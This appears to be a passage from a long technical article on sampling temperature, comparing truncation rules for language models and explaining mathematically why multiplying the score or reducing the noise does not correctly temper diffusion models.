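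| Model | Correct at T = 0.7 (%) | Correct at T = 1.0 (%) | Correct at T = 1.3 (%) | Cut off at T = 0.7 (%) | Cut off at T = 1.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 11 | 86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 | 29 | 43 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 0 | 38 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 | 47 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 27.3 | 0 | 29 |
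| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 26 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 9 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 13 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 10 | 12 |

The first six models lost between 17 and 38 points from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. On GSM8K, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B had large losses, of 30 and 38 points. The two groups are less distinct than the labels "fragile" and "robust" suggest, since OLMo-3-7B lost 17 points (95 per cent interval 10 to 25) and Mistral-7B lost 9 (1 to 18), and these intervals overlap.

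The six fragile models collapsed because they often failed to give an answer. The share of their outputs that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. In a typical failure, Llama-3.1-8B begins with a sensible first step, loses coherence partway through, and then produces unrelated words until it reaches the limit.

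Longer answers give the model more chances to go wrong in this way. The median answer was 212 tokens long on GSM8K and 398 on MMLU-Pro. If each token had a 1 in 500 chance of derailing the text, 65 per cent of 212-token answers would avoid derailment, compared with 45 per cent of 398-token answers. La Rosa also tested three models at temperatures up to 2.0, and all three collapsed at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. Even Gemma-3-12B, whose score had barely dropped at T = 1.3, had lost 84 points on GSM8K by T = 2.0.

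How well a model tolerates high temperature depends partly on post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in post-training, yet Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. The collapse is not limited to one inference engine, since Llama-3.2-3B lost almost as much when La Rosa ran it in different software at full precision.

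### When truncation helps

La Rosa also tested ten of the models with each truncation rule at its usual setting: top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ with n = 1. Truncation made almost no difference for the six robust models in this group at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, but there were so few questions that La Rosa could rule out only gains of more than 9 points.

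At T = 1.3, every rule improved accuracy on the four fragile models included in the comparison. For each model and task, the best rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because the best rule was chosen after seeing the results.

Once a model has collapsed, the choice of truncation rule and whether it comes before or after the temperature can matter a lot. On MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3, averaged over several levels of numerical precision, Llama-3.1-8B answered 7 per cent of questions correctly without truncation, 16 per cent with top-p, 27 with top-k, 40 with min-p and 49 with top-nσ. Plain sampling at T = 0.7 scored 48 per cent, and greedy decoding 54. Applying top-p before the temperature instead of after it raised the score from 16 to 38 per cent, as one would expect if a flattened tail makes top-p admit many bad tokens.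 At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in the main comparison.

For a task with one correct answer, truncation mostly repairs damage that a lower temperature would have avoided. La Rosa recommends choosing the model and temperature first, then the truncation rule. A user can check a model for fragility without knowing any correct answers by running the same prompts at temperatures 0.7 and 1.3 and comparing how often outputs hit the length limit and how often they lack the requested answer format. In La Rosa's runs, changes in these two rates separated the fragile models from the robust ones.

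The study's 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, although a second set from all fourteen subjects gave a similar picture on three models. Results can also vary between runs. La Rosa counts Llama-3.1-8B as the only model that had lost accuracy by T = 1.0, yet Hermes-3-8B fell by 11 points in one run and not at all in another. The models ran without extended reasoning, and when Qwen3-8B did reason at length in a small check, it lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro. The study did not measure diversity or test creative writing, which is what researchers designed truncation for.

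### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular because of stronger claims about its benefits. In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues introduced the rule and reported that it produced better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. They wrote that human judges had "consistently" scored it higher "across all settings". Their paper was among the twenty highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

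In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the data. The original paper had left out the judges' scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, for quality and for diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Min-p was significantly better in five of these twelve comparisons. After they corrected for the risk of false positives across twelve tests, the only significant advantage left was min-p's better quality than plain sampling at T = 3. The original paper had instead pooled all the settings into one test, including top-p at 0.1, which discards nearly every token.

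Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, in which min-p beat the other methods at some high temperatures. But at each of those temperatures, min-p scored lower on both quality and diversity than it did at a lower temperature. A user who wants good and varied stories would do better to lower the temperature than to change the truncation rule.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether min-p had benefited from more tuning, since a method's best score tends to rise with the number of settings tried. They ran GSM8K on nine models of different sizes, at 31 temperatures, with six settings for each truncation rule, and compared each rule's best score after the same number of tries. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it scored highest on two models.

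In the original comparison, which used a language model as judge, min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. The published table also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0 per cent rather than 50.1) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1 per cent rather than 50.4).

This criticism applies to the evidence for min-p and does not prove that the rule is useless. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it may help at high temperatures, where overall results are worse. La Rosa also found that min-p rescued models that had collapsed but did little for the rest. The original accuracy tests used temperatures of 1.5 to 3, where plain sampling collapses, so a gain there is little evidence that min-p helps at ordinary settings.

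### Rules for very high temperatures

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, want temperature to vary the choice among good tokens without letting bad ones in. Their rule sorts the logits from highest to lowest and looks for a cliff. For each position i it computes

w_i = (ℓ_i − ℓ_{i+1}) / (R · i),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. The rule keeps all tokens down to the position with the largest w_i. Temperature scales the drops and R alike, so the cliff stays in the same place. If the logits are almost flat, a fallback sets a minimum number of tokens. Ding and colleagues compute it before applying the temperature, which it needs, since the fallback by itself would change with T.

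The table gives their GSM8K accuracy for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 75.4 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 76.3 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 75.4 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Top-nσ | 75.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 74.8 |

At T = 1, the truncation rules score within about two points of one another. At higher temperatures, only top-nσ and Min-k still score well. Here too, the temperature at which the others fail depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B, all five rules still scored about 92 per cent at T = 3. Four people compared 200 pairs of texts generated with Min-k and top-nσ. They preferred Min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, and called the rest ties. The difference is not significant.

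This stability may come with a loss of the variety that a high temperature is supposed to provide. On the five tokens above, the drops between successive logits are 0.69, 0.51, 0.76 and 0.85. Dividing them by their positions gives 0.69, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.21. The first value is the largest, so Min-k keeps one token and the temperature has no effect. Whenever the top token is twice as probable as the next, Min-k can keep ten tokens only if the tenth is at least 1,000 times as probable as the eleventh. At T = 10 the program chooses almost evenly among the tokens that remain. A model that still solves three quarters of its problems at that temperature probably has only one token to choose from at most steps. Raising T may therefore not increase variety, so a user who wants variety should measure it at the chosen setting.

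All the rules so far look only at the model's probabilities, which do not show why the model is undecided. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each may be two good ways to begin a sentence, or two answers to a sum of which one is wrong. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, try to separate these cases. They define the sampling risk of a partial text x as

risk(x) = R(x) − E_v [ R(x, v) ].

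R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from that point leads to the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the program draws the next token v at random and then continues greedily. In one example, the model is working out a shopping bill and has written "So the cleats cost". The greedy token, 20, leads to the right total, while 30 leads to a wrong one. If the model drew 20 with probability 0.7 and every other choice led to a wrong total, the risk would be 0.3.

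Computing the risk this way requires generating many full continuations, so Troshin and colleagues do it only for training examples. About 500 problems were enough to train a small classifier that predicts the risk from the model's internal activations. During generation, the program takes the most probable token wherever the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at a high temperature elsewhere, with min-p as a further safeguard.

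Troshin and colleagues compared the methods by the area under the quality-diversity curve, measuring quality by accuracy and diversity by the variety of wording among correct answers. On GSM8K, selective sampling scored 0.42, min-p and top-k 0.38, and top-p 0.32. On a variant of GSM8K with altered names and numbers, selective sampling scored 0.47 and the best of the others 0.40. The existing rules mostly followed the same curve, and only selective sampling reached a better one. But it needs a classifier for each model and training problems with checkable answers, and they demonstrated it only on Llama-3.1-8B.

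### Temperature when drawing many answers

A higher temperature can be worth its drawbacks when a user draws many answers and can recognise a correct one. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) compared drawing all the answers at one temperature with spreading them over several. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of problems in mathematics, programming and social reasoning. For each problem they drew 1,024 answers at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy answer.

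Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, because a model solves most of the problems it can solve at any setting. Temperature did affect which of the remaining problems a model occasionally solved. When Wu and colleagues counted successes at any temperature, rather than only at T = 0.6, the models solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more of the problems, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 18 points.

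Most of these comparisons set about 12,000 answers against 1,000, so the larger number could explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-4B on the thirty problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Raising the number of answers at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems with valid reasoning. It produced some correct final answers, but a second model judged the reasoning behind them invalid. Spreading the answers over several temperatures solved two more problems, which raised the score by 6.7 points. This is the only comparison that used equal numbers of answers, and its result rests on one model and two problems.

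Wu and colleagues argue that some hard problems can be solved only at particular temperatures. Their example is a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. Chance could easily explain that difference, because a model with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 14 per cent of the time. The plateau at 13,312 answers is better evidence that the choice of temperature matters.

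Spreading answers over several temperatures is a sensible hedge, since no single temperature was best for all problems, and with few answers the mixture did about as well as any fixed setting. Getting the full gain requires 1,024 answers at each of twelve temperatures, which takes about twelve times the compute of generating 1,024 answers at one temperature.

In one comparison, the method matched a model with extra training. Polaris-4B-Preview is a version of Qwen3-4B trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Polaris had a clear lead when each model had only a few attempts, and Qwen3-4B did not catch up with more attempts at a single temperature. Across all temperatures from 0 to 1.4, however, Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 problems, as many as Polaris.

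### What temperature cannot restore

Some problems remained unsolved at every temperature, and Wu and colleagues conclude that these probably require further training. Temperature only rescales the scores the model already assigns to tokens, which also limits how much it can restore variety lost in post-training.

Suppose a model originally began its stories in three ways, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and post-training changed these to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Raising the temperature to 2 gives 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06, and a temperature of 4 gives 0.62, 0.22 and 0.17. No temperature restores the original distribution, because restoring the ratio between the first two openings would take a temperature of about 31, while restoring the ratio between the first and third would take about 11. If post-training had also changed which of two openings was more likely, no temperature could undo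 that.

The attempt would ruin the text long before it got that far, because the same temperature applies to every token. A temperature of 4 might make the openings reasonably varied, but it would also flatten the probabilities in the middle of words and sums, where only one continuation is right. Truncation can protect those steps, but it may also remove the rare openings. In this example, min-p at 0.05 discards both rare openings at T = 1, because each is less than a twentieth as probable as the first.

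### Why token-by-token temperature is short-sighted

A low temperature has a different problem, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. The three possible texts therefore have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the most probable text begins with B.

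At a temperature of 0.25, β = 4, so tempering whole texts raises their probabilities to the fourth power, giving 0.0081, 0.0081 and 0.0256. After rescaling, the chance that B comes first rises from 40 per cent to 61 per cent. Token-by-token temperature uses only the probabilities of the first token at this step, giving 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 for A and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for B, so the chance of B falls to about 16.5 per cent. As T approaches 0, the chance of B approaches 100 per cent when whole texts are tempered and 0 per cent with token-by-token temperature, although neither text that begins with A is as probable as the one that begins with B.

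The difference is a factor that depends on what can follow. Under the true tempered distribution, the probability of a first token a is proportional to

p(a)^β · Σ_c p(c | a)^β,

where the sum runs over every possible continuation c. Token-by-token temperature leaves out the sum. For B the sum is 1, and for A it is 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, which turns A's 0.1296 into the correct 0.0162. At low temperatures the sum favours tokens that lead to one highly probable continuation over tokens whose probability is spread over many. Above T = 1 it works the other way. At T = 2 tempering whole texts picks B 37 per cent of the time, and token-by-token temperature picks it 45 per cent of the time.

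In real text, the sum covers every possible continuation, and there are too many to add up exactly, so methods that apply temperature to whole sequences have to estimate the sum or avoid it.

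## Why multiplying the score or reducing the noise does not lower the temperature

Tempering whole images is harder still than tempering whole texts, because a diffusion sampler has less to work with than a language model.

### What a diffusion step lacks

The noise that a diffusion network predicts is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a vague shape is equally likely to become a cat or a dog, the prediction points halfway between the two. The output doesn't represent the cat and the dog separately, so a program can't make either one more likely.

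Favouring probable images after generating them would avoid this problem, but it requires their densities, which take a lot of computation. The usual method runs the deterministic sampler and tracks how much each step squeezes the space around the sample, because squeezing raises the density. An exact calculation needs a derivative for every number in the image at every step, and a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) instead uses a lower bound on the log density, summed over the noise levels. The network's scores may not even correspond to a single consistent density, because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the output of an ordinary network need not be the gradient of any function.

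A user could reduce the fresh noise that the stochastic sampler adds at every step, but the deterministic sampler adds none, and some models work well only with deterministic sampling. Xu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model that turns text into images, did much worse with stochastic sampling than with deterministic sampling at the same compute.

### Where the shortcut goes wrong

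The score seems to offer a way around all this. Taking the logarithm of the tempered distribution gives

log p_β(x) = β log p(x) − log Z_β, so ∇ log p_β(x) = β ∇ log p(x).

Multiplying the network's output by β at every step does not temper the whole distribution, even though a diffusion sampler needs only the score and the unknown constant Z_β disappears from the tempered distribution's score.

The identity is exact, but it applies to clean data, and the network supplies scores for noisy data. To generate from the tempered distribution, the sampler needs the scores of the densities obtained by tempering the data distribution and then adding noise. Multiplying the network's output by β gives the scores of densities to which noise was added before tempering. Li and colleagues point out that the two sequences of densities generally differ. They agree only when the noise reaches zero, at the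 end of sampling.

The order of tempering and adding noise matters, as a small example shows. Suppose the data take only two values, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the noise swaps them a quarter of the time. Tempering first at β = 2 raises the probability of A to 0.94, and the noise then lowers it to 0.72. Adding the noise first lowers the probability of A to 0.65, and tempering then raises it to 0.78.

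### A proof for any data

The same holds for Gaussian noise and any data distribution. Let p_s be the density of the data after adding Gaussian noise of variance s. As s grows, the density spreads out like heat in a metal bar and obeys the heat equation,

∂p_s/∂s = ½ Δp_s,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in all directions.

Suppose that the order did not matter over some range of noise levels. Then p_s^β, multiplied by some factor c(s) to make it add up to 1, would be the tempered data with noise of variance s added, so it would obey the heat equation too. The two sides of that equation can be worked out from the rule for p_s:

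∂(p_s^β)/∂s = ½ β p_s^(β−1) Δp_s

½ Δ(p_s^β) = ½ β p_s^(β−1) Δp_s + ½ β(β − 1) p_s^β |∇ log p_s|².

The second line has an extra term. The factor c(s) can absorb it only if

c′(s)/c(s) = ½ β(β − 1) |∇ log p_s(x)|²

at every point x. The left side does not depend on x, so the score would need the same length everywhere. But a noisy density is smooth and fades to zero far away, so it has a highest point, and there the score is zero. The score would therefore be zero everywhere and the density would be flat, which is impossible for a density that adds up to 1. The only exceptions are β = 1, which changes nothing, and β = 0, which is not a distribution at all.

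The proof uses the variance exploding recipe, but it also holds for the variance preserving recipe, which differs only by shrinking the image, because shrinking before or after tempering gives the same result. Under both recipes, the order of tempering and noising therefore matters for every data distribution and every temperature other than 1.

### One Gaussian, worked in full

The size of the error is easiest to see when the data come from a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In this example, the noise variance s falls from 100 to 0 during sampling, and β = 4, so the final samples should have a variance of 0.25.

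The noisy data have variance 1 + s, so their score at x is −x/(1 + s). If the data are tempered first, the noisy variance is 0.25 + s and the score is −x/(0.25 + s). The correct multiplier is the ratio of the two scores:

(1 + s) / (0.25 + s).

The correct multiplier is about 1.01 at s = 100, 1.6 at s = 1 and 3.9 at s = 0.01, and it reaches 4 only at the end of sampling. Strong noise hides the difference between data of variance 1 and data of variance 0.25, so the score should be almost unchanged at first. A constant multiplier of 4 therefore pulls the samples towards the centre about four times too hard while the noise is strong.

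The result depends on the sampler. When the stochastic sampler lowers the noise variance s by a small amount δ, the pull multiplies x by 1 − 4δ/(1 + s), which lowers the sample variance V by 8Vδ/(1 + s). Fresh noise then adds δ. If V equals (1 + s)/7, the pull removes 8δ/7, so V falls by δ/7 overall. Since (1 + s)/7 falls by the same amount, V stays equal to it. The samples start with a variance of 100, well above this level, but the pull removes the excess long before the end, so the final variance, at s = 0, is 1/7, or about 0.143.

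The deterministic sampler pulls half as hard and adds no noise. Each x then shrinks in proportion to (1 + s)², and the variance in proportion to (1 + s)⁴. As 1 + s falls from 101 to 1, the variance falls by a factor of about 104 million, from 100 to about one millionth, so almost every sample ends up at nearly the same value.

The other shortcut leaves the score unchanged and halves the added noise, which divides the variance of that noise by 4. At each step, the pull removes 2Vδ/(1 + s) and the noise restores δ/4. A variance that starts on the line V = (1 + s)/4 stays on it and ends at exactly 0.25. The samples start above this line and a little of the excess remains, so the final variance is about 0.257.

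The table adds a high temperature, β = 0.5, for which the variance should double.

| Method | Final variance at β = 4 (target 0.25) | Final variance at β = 0.5 (target 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplier, stochastic sampler | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Constant multiplier β, stochastic sampler | 0.143 | 5.6 |
| Constant multiplier β, deterministic sampler | 0.000001 | 9.95 |
| Added noise divided by √β, ordinary score | 0.257 | 1.99 |

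With a constant multiplier, the same setting can also have different effects in different samplers. At β = 0.5, the final variance depends on the starting noise variance. Starting at 10,000 instead of 100 gives a final variance of about 10 with the stochastic sampler and about 100 with the deterministic one.

### Why one Gaussian is too easy a test

Reducing the noise gives almost exactly the right result in this example, but only because the data are a single Gaussian. In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) worked out what each shortcut omits for general data.

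They start from the premise that a sampler could acceptably follow p_s^β, the tempered distribution of the noisy data. This is the wrong sequence for an ordinary reverse diffusion, but it ends at the right distribution because no noise is left at s = 0. But a sampler with a multiplied score does not follow this path either. In the Gaussian example, p_s^4 has variance (1 + s)/4, while the samples had variance (1 + s)/7.

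To stay on the path, the sampler would have to copy samples in some places and delete them in others while the noise falls. Per unit of noise variance removed, the required rate of copying at a point x is

½ β(β − 1) |∇ log p_s(x)|² if the score is multiplied by β, and

−½ (β − 1) Δ log p_s(x) if the noise is divided by √β.

Only differences in the copying rate between places matter, since copying everything at the same rate leaves the proportions unchanged. The expression for the multiplied score is the extra term from the proof. This term is large where the score has a large magnitude, which for a Gaussian is far from the centre. When β is above 1, a sampler that omits the term has too few samples there, which is why the variance was 0.143 instead of 0.25.

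The expression for reduced noise depends on curvature, which is how sharply the log density bends. The log density of a Gaussian is a parabola, which bends equally everywhere, so the required rate is the same at every point and ignoring it causes no error. The log density of any distribution with several modes bends downwards at the peaks and upwards in the valleys between them, so the rate varies and ignoring it causes an error.

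Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They show that a sampler with reduced noise gives the tempered distribution only if, at every noise level, β times the network's score equals the score of tempered data with a correspondingly smaller amount of noise added. This holds for a standard Gaussian but not for a mixture of Gaussians. Changing the distribution of the starting noise does not remove the problem in general.

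### Two modes

A useful test therefore needs at least two modes. The two humps at −3 and +3 can serve again, equally wide and far apart, with 80 per cent of the probability on the left and 20 per cent on the right. At β = 2 the shares should become 94 and 6 per cent.

When the noise is low, the score near each hump is almost exactly the score of that hump alone, so it contains almost no information about each hump's share. Multiplying the score narrows the humps but can't move samples from one to the other. The shares depend on what happens earlier in sampling, while the noise still merges the humps.

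At that stage the score has the wrong centre. With noise of standard deviation 10, the ordinary data form one broad hump centred near −1.8. The tempered data would form one centred near −2.65, because tempering puts more of the probability on the left. The score is zero at the top of a hump, and β times zero is still zero, so multiplying the score doesn't move the top. Even a multiplier that changes with the noise level, which gave the correct score for one Gaussian, can't give it here.

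For the deterministic sampler with the score doubled, the outcome can be calculated exactly. A starting point leads to the smaller, right-hand mode only if it is above 0.231 times the noisy variance, which is about 23 when the noise begins at a standard deviation of 10. Only about 1 per cent of starting points are that high, so the smaller mode gets 1 per cent of the samples instead of 6 per cent. If the noise begins at a standard deviation of 20, the smaller mode gets about two samples in a million, although starting from stronger noise should make no difference.

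Reducing the noise makes the opposite error in this example. The sample's position, divided by the noisy variance, moves like a random walk with a push towards one hump or the other, and a standard formula gives the chance that such a walk escapes to the right. If the starting noise is large compared with the gap between the humps, a mode with an original share of π ends with

3π² − 2π³ instead of π² / (π² + (1 − π)²).

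For π = 0.2, this is 10.4 per cent instead of 5.9. The sampler moves the shares only about two thirds of the way to their correct values.

A sampler that uses the scores of p_s^β does not sample from p_s^β, and it determines each mode's share of the samples at noise levels where the modes are not yet separate. Li and colleagues write that scaling the score directly gets these shares right and errs only in the widths of the modes. This is true of the density p_s^β as long as the modes are well separated, but not of the sampler's output.

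With more than two modes, a mode's share of the samples depends on its position as well as its weight. While the noise is strong, both shortcuts keep the samples closer to the average of the data than an ordinary sampler would, so modes near the middle tend to gain samples and modes at the edge tend to lose them. Xu and colleagues observed this in a mixture of equally likely, equally wide Gaussians on a line. Tempering should leave their shares equal, but reducing the noise at β = 10 moved samples to the central modes.

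They found the same on a checkerboard pattern, where the points are spread evenly over alternate squares. Raising a constant to a power gives another constant, so correct tempering should not change this distribution. Multiplying the score and reducing the noise both still lost the outer squares. A user who cooled an image model this way would lose unusual images even if they were as probable as typical ones.

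Xu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the handwritten digits in MNIST. With the noise reduced at β = 5, 40 per cent of the generated digits were 1s and 29 per cent were 9s. They wanted to preserve the balance between digits, and this result shows that the shortcut does not. It is weaker evidence that the shortcut differs from true tempering. Handwritten 1s resemble each other closely, and true tempering also favours tight clusters, perhaps by much more. The correct tempered shares are known for the Gaussians and the checkerboard, but not for the ten digits.

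Skreta and colleagues tested a mixture of 40 Gaussians for which they could calculate the scores exactly. Samplers that didn't copy and delete samples did worse than samplers that did, both when they multiplied the score and when they combined a smaller multiplier with reduced noise. The combined version also tended to lose modes. Since the scores were exact, an imperfect network can't explain these errors.

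Another of their tests used a network trained to sample arrangements of 13 particles at a temperature of 2. When they multiplied its scores by 2.5 to reach a temperature of 0.8, the distribution of distances between particles was about four times as far from the correct one as when they used the correction with the same network (0.189 against 0.048, where 0 is a perfect match).

### What happened with images

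Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, tried both methods on a model of 128 × 128-pixel ImageNet photographs. In some runs they multiplied the noise added at each step by a number τ below 1. In others they divided the network's noise prediction by τ, which multiplies the score by 1/τ.

They measured FID, precision and recall over a range of τ. The two methods behaved similarly, and neither substantially improved any measure. At low τ, both precision and recall were low, which means that the samples became less realistic and less varied. A control that concentrates samples on the main modes should lower recall but keep precision high. The images were already blurry and smooth at τ = 0.98.

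The calculation for one Gaussian explains why the two methods looked so similar. At τ = 0.98, reducing the noise leaves samples with 96.0 per cent of the variance they should have at each noise level, and multiplying the score leaves them with 96.1 per cent.

Dhariwal and Nichol do not explain why such a small change spoils the pictures, but one likely cause is that the network receives images with less noise than it expects. A single number drawn with 4 per cent too little variance looks normal. In an image of 49,152 numbers, however, the random variations average out, and the overall variance of the noise differs by only about 0.6 per cent from one draw to the next. A shortfall of 4 per cent is then more than six standard deviations, so the network has practically never seen such an image in training. If it still removes the usual amount of noise, it also removes some of the picture's detail,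 and the result looks smooth.

Ho and Salimans wrote later that year that both shortcuts produce "blurry, low quality samples", but they cited Dhariwal and Nichol for this, so the two papers' claims rest on one experiment. Dieleman wrote in *Guidance* that multiplying the score "invariably yields terrible results", but he didn't describe a test. Li and colleagues have since tried the opposite direction, multiplying the scores of Stable Diffusion XL, an image model, by less than 1 to get more varied pictures of a horse in a field. The pictures they published were noisy but hardly more varied. This fits the Gaussian example, where the same operation at β = 0.5 gave almost three times the intended variance.

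Dieleman concluded from this failure that tempering the joint distribution of all the pixels is "pretty much useless". The evidence does not support this broader conclusion, because multiplying the score does not temper the joint distribution. The bad pictures show that the shortcut fails, but not whether correctly tempered images would look good. Three days after publishing the same post, he added a correction after a reader pointed out that guidance acts on the noisy distributions and not on the distribution of clean images. The correction concerned guidance, but it applies equally to his remark about temperature.

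### What "native" can fairly mean

A defender of the shortcuts could reply that language models do not temper exactly either. Shih and colleagues say that neither kind of model does. They call token-by-token temperature "myopic", which the two-token example with A and B illustrates, and say that many other models have only "pseudo-temperatures", controls whose relation to the tempered distribution is unclear.

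Like each token step in a language model, each step of a stochastic diffusion sampler draws from an explicit distribution, in this case a Gaussian around a predicted mean. Tempering that Gaussian with inverse temperature β divides its variance by β, and dividing the added noise by √β has the same effect. Reducing the noise at every step is therefore the counterpart of token-by-token temperature.

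Token-by-token temperature does not give the exact tempered distribution over whole texts, because the normalising sum differs from one partial text to another. Diffusion models avoid this problem if the variance of each step is fixed in advance, because the normalising constant is then the same for every noisy image. Reducing both the starting noise and the noise at each step therefore gives the exact tempered distribution over whole trajectories, the complete sequences of images from pure noise to finished picture.

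But users want the finished picture, and many trajectories lead to each one. A picture's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its trajectories, and raising each of those to a power before adding them gives a different result from raising the sum to that power. This is the same problem as with tempering and noising. Text does not have this problem because exactly one series of choices produces each sequence of tokens.

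Tempering each step is inexact in both language models and diffusion models, but its practical effect differs. A next-token distribution contains alternatives, such as "hot" and "cold", and a lower temperature moves probability toward the more likely one. The Gaussian in a small diffusion step has a single peak, so tempering it only brings the next image closer to the predicted mean. The choice between a cat and a dog is spread over many steps, so no single step's distribution contains both as alternatives.

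The other difference is what the network receives next. Whichever token a language model draws, its next input is another partial text, usually of a kind found in its training data. Language models can drift into unfamiliar text too, as their repetition at very low temperatures shows, but they normally run at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. In Dhariwal and Nichol's test, a diffusion model already produced blurry images at a setting of 0.98.

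Given these differences, we can call a temperature native to a model if it rescales the probabilities that the model already computes for alternatives while generating, needs no further training or extra runs of the network, and, over a useful range of settings, keeps the network's inputs close to those it was trained on. Autoregressive language models have a native temperature, and continuous diffusion models do not. The definition does not require sampling from the tempered distribution over whole samples, which neither kind of model does.

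The importance of sampling the exact distribution depends on the use. For pictures or stories, a substitute only needs to offer a good trade-off between quality and diversity, and it would be unfair to reject it for being inexact when language models don't sample the exact distribution either. For the 13 particles, β has a physical meaning, so a sampler that gives the wrong distribution gives wrong predictions about the particles, even if each arrangement looks plausible.

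## Whether more probable samples are better samples

Lowering the temperature of a distribution always raises the average log density of its samples. So even exact low-temperature sampling would be useful for images only if images with higher density are better.

### What the densest images look like

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. Their sampler removes noise in the usual way down to a chosen level, then applies the full score term without adding fresh noise, which is the limiting case of the reduced-noise shortcut. For Gaussian data, the sampler produces the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For other data it is an approximation, used because an exact search would take about 400,000 times as much computation per step for a 256 × 256 pixel image.

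The result depends on when the sampler stops adding noise. If it stops early, while the noise is strong, the pictures come out blank. If it stops midway, they look like cartoons, although the training data contained none. If it stops late, they look like blurred photographs.

These pictures have far higher probability density than ordinary samples. For a model of faces, the average negative log density was 1.01 bits per pixel value for ordinary samples and −4.01 for these pictures. (The figure can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) Each picture has 196,608 pixel values, so the density was higher by a factor of about 2^987,000.

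A sampler that adds no noise might produce smooth pictures whatever their density, but a test on real photographs avoids this problem. Karczewski and colleagues blurred photographs of faces and found that the model's density rose with the strength of the blur. They also compared each picture's density with the size of its PNG file, which is smaller for plainer pictures. The correlation between high density and small files was 0.97, but the sample included photographs blurred almost beyond recognition, which makes a strong correlation easier to find.

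Some of this may come from errors in the networks, which never saw blank pictures or cartoons in training. But even a perfect model's point of highest density can look nothing like its samples.

### Why the densest point is unlike a typical sample

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads, so that total comes up about 8 per cent of the time, while all heads practically never comes up.

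In continuous distributions, volume takes the place of the number of sequences. According to Stan, a statistical software project, the density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highest around the centre, but the volume there is tiny. For example, a picture of pure static can be made from 49,152 independent values drawn from a standard normal distribution. The picture with the highest density is flat grey, with every value at zero. It is about 10^10,673 times as dense as a typical sample, yet in practice every sample looks like static. A sample's distance from the grey picture is almost always between 219 and 225.

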